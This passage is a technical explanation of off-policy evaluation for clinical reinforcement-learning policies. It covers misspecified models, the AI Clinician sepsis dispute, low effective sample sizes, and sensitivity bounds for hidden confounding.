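Agreement between a simulation and importance sampling is therefore some evidence against a wrong functional form, provided the ESS is adequate. Agreement between a simulation and FQE is weaker evidence, because the two methods are the same calculation when the model is a table of counts. Neither kind of agreement is much evidence about the last three rows. In the simulated sepsis ward described earlier, the model and importance sampling both estimated a higher value for a policy that was much worse than the one it would have replaced.

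### A misspecified model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also tests what happens when the model has the wrong form and the behaviour probabilities are known exactly. Each simulated person has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, and is treated once or not at all. Treatment has a benefit of 2 + x₁, and the target policy treats everyone for whom x₁ + x₂ is positive. The analyst fits a linear regression to 1,000 records, either with all the right terms or with the term that lets the benefit vary with x₁ left out.

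When the regression has the right terms, including one that lets the benefit of treatment vary with x₁, it and the doubly robust estimator are both almost unbiased over 20 repetitions. Without that term, the regression's bias is −0.072 and the doubly robust estimator's is 0.002. This regression slightly underestimates the policy's true value of about 2.28 because it assumes that everyone benefits equally, while the policy mainly treats people with a high x₁, who benefit more than average.

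The sign of the error depends on the policy. If the rule is reversed to treat only people for whom x₁ + x₂ is negative, the same regression again gives about 2.21, because half the population still gets the treatment. The true value is now 1.72, so the estimate is 0.49 too high. An analyst who uses this regression to search for the best policy will choose to treat everyone, and the regression overstates that policy's value by about 0.13. A regression with the wrong form can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but inflation becomes systematic when someone selects a policy for its high estimate.

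Correcting for bias can increase the total error. In the home-visiting simulation, with 500 trajectories of 16 periods, a wrong model overestimated the value by 0.377. The doubly robust estimator with an equally wrong Q̂ and the right behaviour probabilities had no detectable bias. But its weights varied so much that its root mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 0.41 for the biased model. When the behaviour probabilities were wrong too, its bias was 1.71.

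An analyst who trusts the Markov assumption can avoid the long products by weighting each logged state by how often the target policy visits it in that period, relative to the logging policy. In the same simulation, this cut the relative error of importance sampling over 64 periods from 2.06 to 0.13. The fitted model had an error of 0.03, but it had the right form there.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about such estimates concerns the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 and Ji and colleagues later rebuilt. Komorowski and colleagues had used weighted importance sampling to support their claim that the policy would outperform clinicians.

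*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 objection that the method may learn to recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The treatments clinicians use most for these patients have consistently poor outcomes, while rare treatments may have high but noisy estimated values. This is the optimiser's curse, and its effects are worst for the sickest patients.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers answered a critique by Jeter and colleagues. They argued that importance sampling uses only the stretches where the clinicians and the policy agree, regardless of which was right where they disagreed, and that nothing indicated that the policy favoured the least sick patients. They also acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that, with their estimator, "the bootstrap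 confidence interval may also be biased".

Others pointed out that the same kind of estimate can favour an absurd policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy of never treating critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so those who died get weights close to zero and their deaths barely affect the estimate, as in the example with 50 severe patients. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) applied weighted importance sampling to the AI Clinician and to a policy that gives no drugs, using four different models of the clinicians' behaviour. The no-drug policy evidently scored well, since the paper objects that never treating sepsis "clearly goes against intuition".

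*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that AI Clinician II, a successor evaluated with more estimators, beat both the clinicians and the original policy on weighted importance sampling, a fitted value function and a weighted doubly robust estimate. The last two use the same value function, so they are not independent. The paper also capped each trajectory's importance ratio at ten billion, which would do little to stop one patient from dominating the estimate.

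Work from 2026 shows that the problem remains. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a separate value network picks among them. They compared it with others on 500 held-out patients, scoring survival as 1 and death as −1, with discounting. The gains below are over the clinicians:

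| Policy | Gain, doubly robust | Gain, FQE | ESS out of 500 | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate clinicians | −1.15 | +0.02 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Value-based policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −1.18 | +0.08 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Language model with selection | +0.21 | +0.12 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Value network alone | +0.26 | +0.12 | 1.1 | 92% |

The main result is a gain of 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.30, and the FQE estimate is consistent with it. But one patient accounts for two-thirds of the total weight in the trajectory diagnostics. The first row suggests that the doubly robust figures mean little at this sample size, since a network that copies clinicians is unlikely to do so much worse than they do. Some estimates in the study also fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1.

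The narrow interval isn't reassuring either. About 85 per cent of the test patients survived, so two patients picked at random would both have survived 72 per cent of the time. If the few patients with most of the weight survived, resampling the same 500 people will seldom produce a low estimate. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from refitting the models.

Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the two estimators more informative than either one alone. This is true for errors in the weights, which FQE doesn't use, but the doubly robust estimate starts from the same FQE predictions, so the two can share FQE's errors. FQE estimates the clinicians' value at 0.57. The doubly robust estimate is 0.67, and for the clinicians it should be close to the observed average. The difference of 0.10 is nearly as large as the FQE gain of 0.12. If FQE undervalues the new policy by the same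 amount, the error cancels in the gain, but the log isn't enough to determine whether it does.

At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the clinicians' behaviour until the weights were reasonably even. The estimated gain was 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17. This doesn't refute the first result, because a policy closer to the clinicians' behaviour has less room to produce different outcomes, but it is the better-supported estimate. They discuss the low ESS and say that the policy needs prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

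Such weights are common in this field. Pei and colleagues cite an earlier sepsis study with an ESS of 3.3 out of 2,531 admissions. In Rhee's study of the Korean stroke registry, the ESS was 0.21 per cent, and the policies' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times those of FQE. Retrospective estimates of this quality can't show whether such a policy is better or worse than clinicians, so the original argument over the AI Clinician is still statistically unresolved.

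### A range of plausible models

The analyst can calculate the range of gains compatible with the data, rather than another single estimate. If 38 of 40 customers stayed after the new letter, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the staying probability p runs from about 0.835 to 0.986. At these two limits, V = 1 / (1 − 0.95p) is 4.84 and 15.8. The gain could therefore be anywhere from −30 to +129 per cent, a range that includes the claimed 49 per cent. If 380 of 400 customers had stayed, the range would be 19 to 79 per cent.

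A robust Markov decision process extends this to many states. It replaces each estimated distribution of next states with a set U(s,a), such as all distributions that fit the confidence intervals. The guaranteed value of a policy then satisfies

V(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ min Σ P(s′)V(s′),

where the minimum is over all P in U(s,π(s)) and the sum is over next states. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper end. For the new letter, the minimum is at 0.835 and the result is again 4.84.

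This calculation assumes the worst in every state at once. Independent errors largely cancel across states, so for the earlier policy that visits 100 states equally often, the robust range is about ten times wider than sampling error justifies. The analyst can get a less pessimistic range by repeatedly resampling complete trajectories, refitting the model and recomputing the gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against resampling single transitions, because transitions from the same episode are not independent. Resampling fails when counts are very small. If all 40 customers had stayed, every resample would give 100 per cent and the interval would have no width.

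Both methods account only for the sources of uncertainty built into them. In the treatment example, 474 of 500 treated patients stayed active, so the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 19 to 73 per cent and excludes the true gain, which is zero.

### How strong a hidden factor would erase the gain

To include hidden confounding, the analyst has to consider what would have happened to patients who did not receive the action. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of the next state under an imposed action as

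P(s′|s,do(a)) = Σ P(a′|s) T(s,a,a′,s′),

where the sum is over logged actions a′. T is the probability that patients who received a′ would have reached s′ if they had received a instead. The log shows T only where a′ = a.

With no restrictions on the rest, the bounds are Manski's worst-case limits, described earlier. In the treatment example, the staying probability is then between 0.474 and 0.974, so the gain is between −74 and +94 per cent.

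Bounds like these can never rule out a zero gain, except for savings on the cost of the actions. Any log could arise if the treatment did nothing and clinicians could foresee perfectly which patients would do well. To conclude more, the analyst has to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the choice of action.

A common way to do this is the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that the odds of treatment given the recorded state differ by a factor of at most Λ from the odds given both the recorded state and the hidden factor. With Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding.

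The recorded odds in the example are 1 to 1. If Λ is 4, a patient's true probability of treatment can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so each treated patient may stand for between 1.25 and 5 patients in the whole population. Of the 500 treated patients, 26 were lost. In the worst case each of them stands for 5, which makes 130 losses among 1,000 patients and a staying probability of 0.870. In general the worst case is 26 × (1 + Λ) losses:

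| Λ | Staying probability under treatment | Gain from always treating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | +46% |
| 1.5 | 0.935 to 0.957 | +30% to +59% |
| 2 | 0.922 to 0.961 | +17% to +67% |
| 2.85 | 0.900 to 0.965 | 0% to +74% |
| 4 | 0.870 to 0.968 | −16% to +79% |
| No limit | 0.474 to 0.974 | −74% to +94% |

A hidden factor that multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by 2.85 is therefore enough to erase the gain. The earlier E-value of 5.1 is higher because it also limits the factor's effect on the outcome, while Λ limits only the factor's link with treatment.

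The analyst then has to judge whether 2.85 is plausible. One way is to measure how much the odds of treatment change when the model leaves out a recorded factor, such as blood pressure, and to assume that the hidden factor has no larger effect. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Bruns-Smith (2021) used values between 1.4 and 2.5 for intensive-care data. In the treatment example the true Λ is 4, because clinicians can see how ill their patients are. An analyst who set Λ to 2.5 would report a gain of at least 6 per cent from a treatment that has no effect.

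### When the bounds are too wide

The usual objection to such bounds is that they become useless over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues (2020) studied this with a limit Γ on how much the odds of treatment can differ between two values of the hidden factor. In the example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for mild cases and 1 to 4 for severe ones, which makes Γ 16, so values of Γ and Λ are not interchangeable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that their bounds grow exponentially with the number of decisions if every decision may be confounded, and stop being useful at a Γ of about 1.5. An error of a factor of 1.5 in each ratio compounds to a factor of 58 over ten decisions.

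They solve this by allowing confounding at only one decision, which the analyst names in advance. With that restriction, the policy comparisons in their sepsis and autism applications held up to a Γ above 5. The restriction suits a case where one choice, such as whether to admit a patient to intensive care, relied on a doctor's impression and protocols governed the rest. It is hard to defend for a policy that adjusts doses every four hours.

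Kallus and Zhou (2020) keep the bounds manageable over an unlimited horizon by assuming instead that the hidden factor is independent of the past, given the current state. The factor may still affect every decision. The analyst can then bound the probabilities for one period and use those bounds in the value formula, as in the table above. The assumption holds in the treatment example because severity is redrawn every period. In most real illnesses, a patient who was severely ill this morning probably still is this afternoon, so the assumption fails unless the recorded state captures that persistence.

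Bruns-Smith's method, as described in the survey, relies on the same independence. It combines the ordinary average of the next value with the average over the worst outcomes. For Λ = 4 and equal recorded odds, the worst-case staying probability is 0.625 times the ordinary average plus 0.375 times the average in the worst fifth of treated cases. All the losses fall in that fifth, where only 74 per cent stay active, so the result is 0.625 × 0.948 + 0.375 × 0.74 = 0.870, as in the table. The same calculation works when the value is estimated by regression, so the method is practical with many states.

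Continuous doses need another assumption, because the log contains almost no patients who received exactly 4.37 units, for example, and so hardly restricts what the effect of that dose could be. Huang and colleagues assume that outcomes change gradually with the dose, the state and the dose the clinician actually chose. They also assume that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step. Policies trained on the resulting pessimistic model had much higher reported success rates than a standard method on simulated tasks with confounded demonstrations. This is evidence that the pessimism is useful for training, but not that the bounds on a gain are accurate.

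A wide bound can still be informative. If Λ = 1.2 is enough to erase a claimed gain, the claim depends on almost perfect records, and a narrow confidence interval would not show this. Reporting the value of Λ at which the gain disappears also avoids having to defend one particular limit on Λ.

To narrow the bounds without stronger assumptions about the hidden factor, the analyst needs another kind of information. Suppose the hospital assigns patients at random to two wards that differ only in how many patients they treat, with one treating 60 per cent and the other 40 per cent. If both wards keep 90 per cent of patients active, the estimated effect of treatment is (0.90 − 0.90) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0, regardless of how the clinicians chose whom to treat. Economists call the ward an instrumental variable. Real hospitals seldom assign wards at random, and wards usually differ in more than one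 treatment.

Tang and Wiens instead ask experts what would have happened under actions missing from the log. Adding the answers as extra records would distort the mix of cases. In their example, half the cases have a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0, whatever the action. Suppose the log has one record of each, and an expert correctly says that the first case would also have had a reward of 1 under another action. Adding that answer as a record raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3. Their estimator splits each record's weight between the real outcome and the expert's answer, so the mix of cases stays the same. Its accuracy depends on the experts, and a clinician who already believes in the new treatment may predict the gain that the analyst is trying to check.
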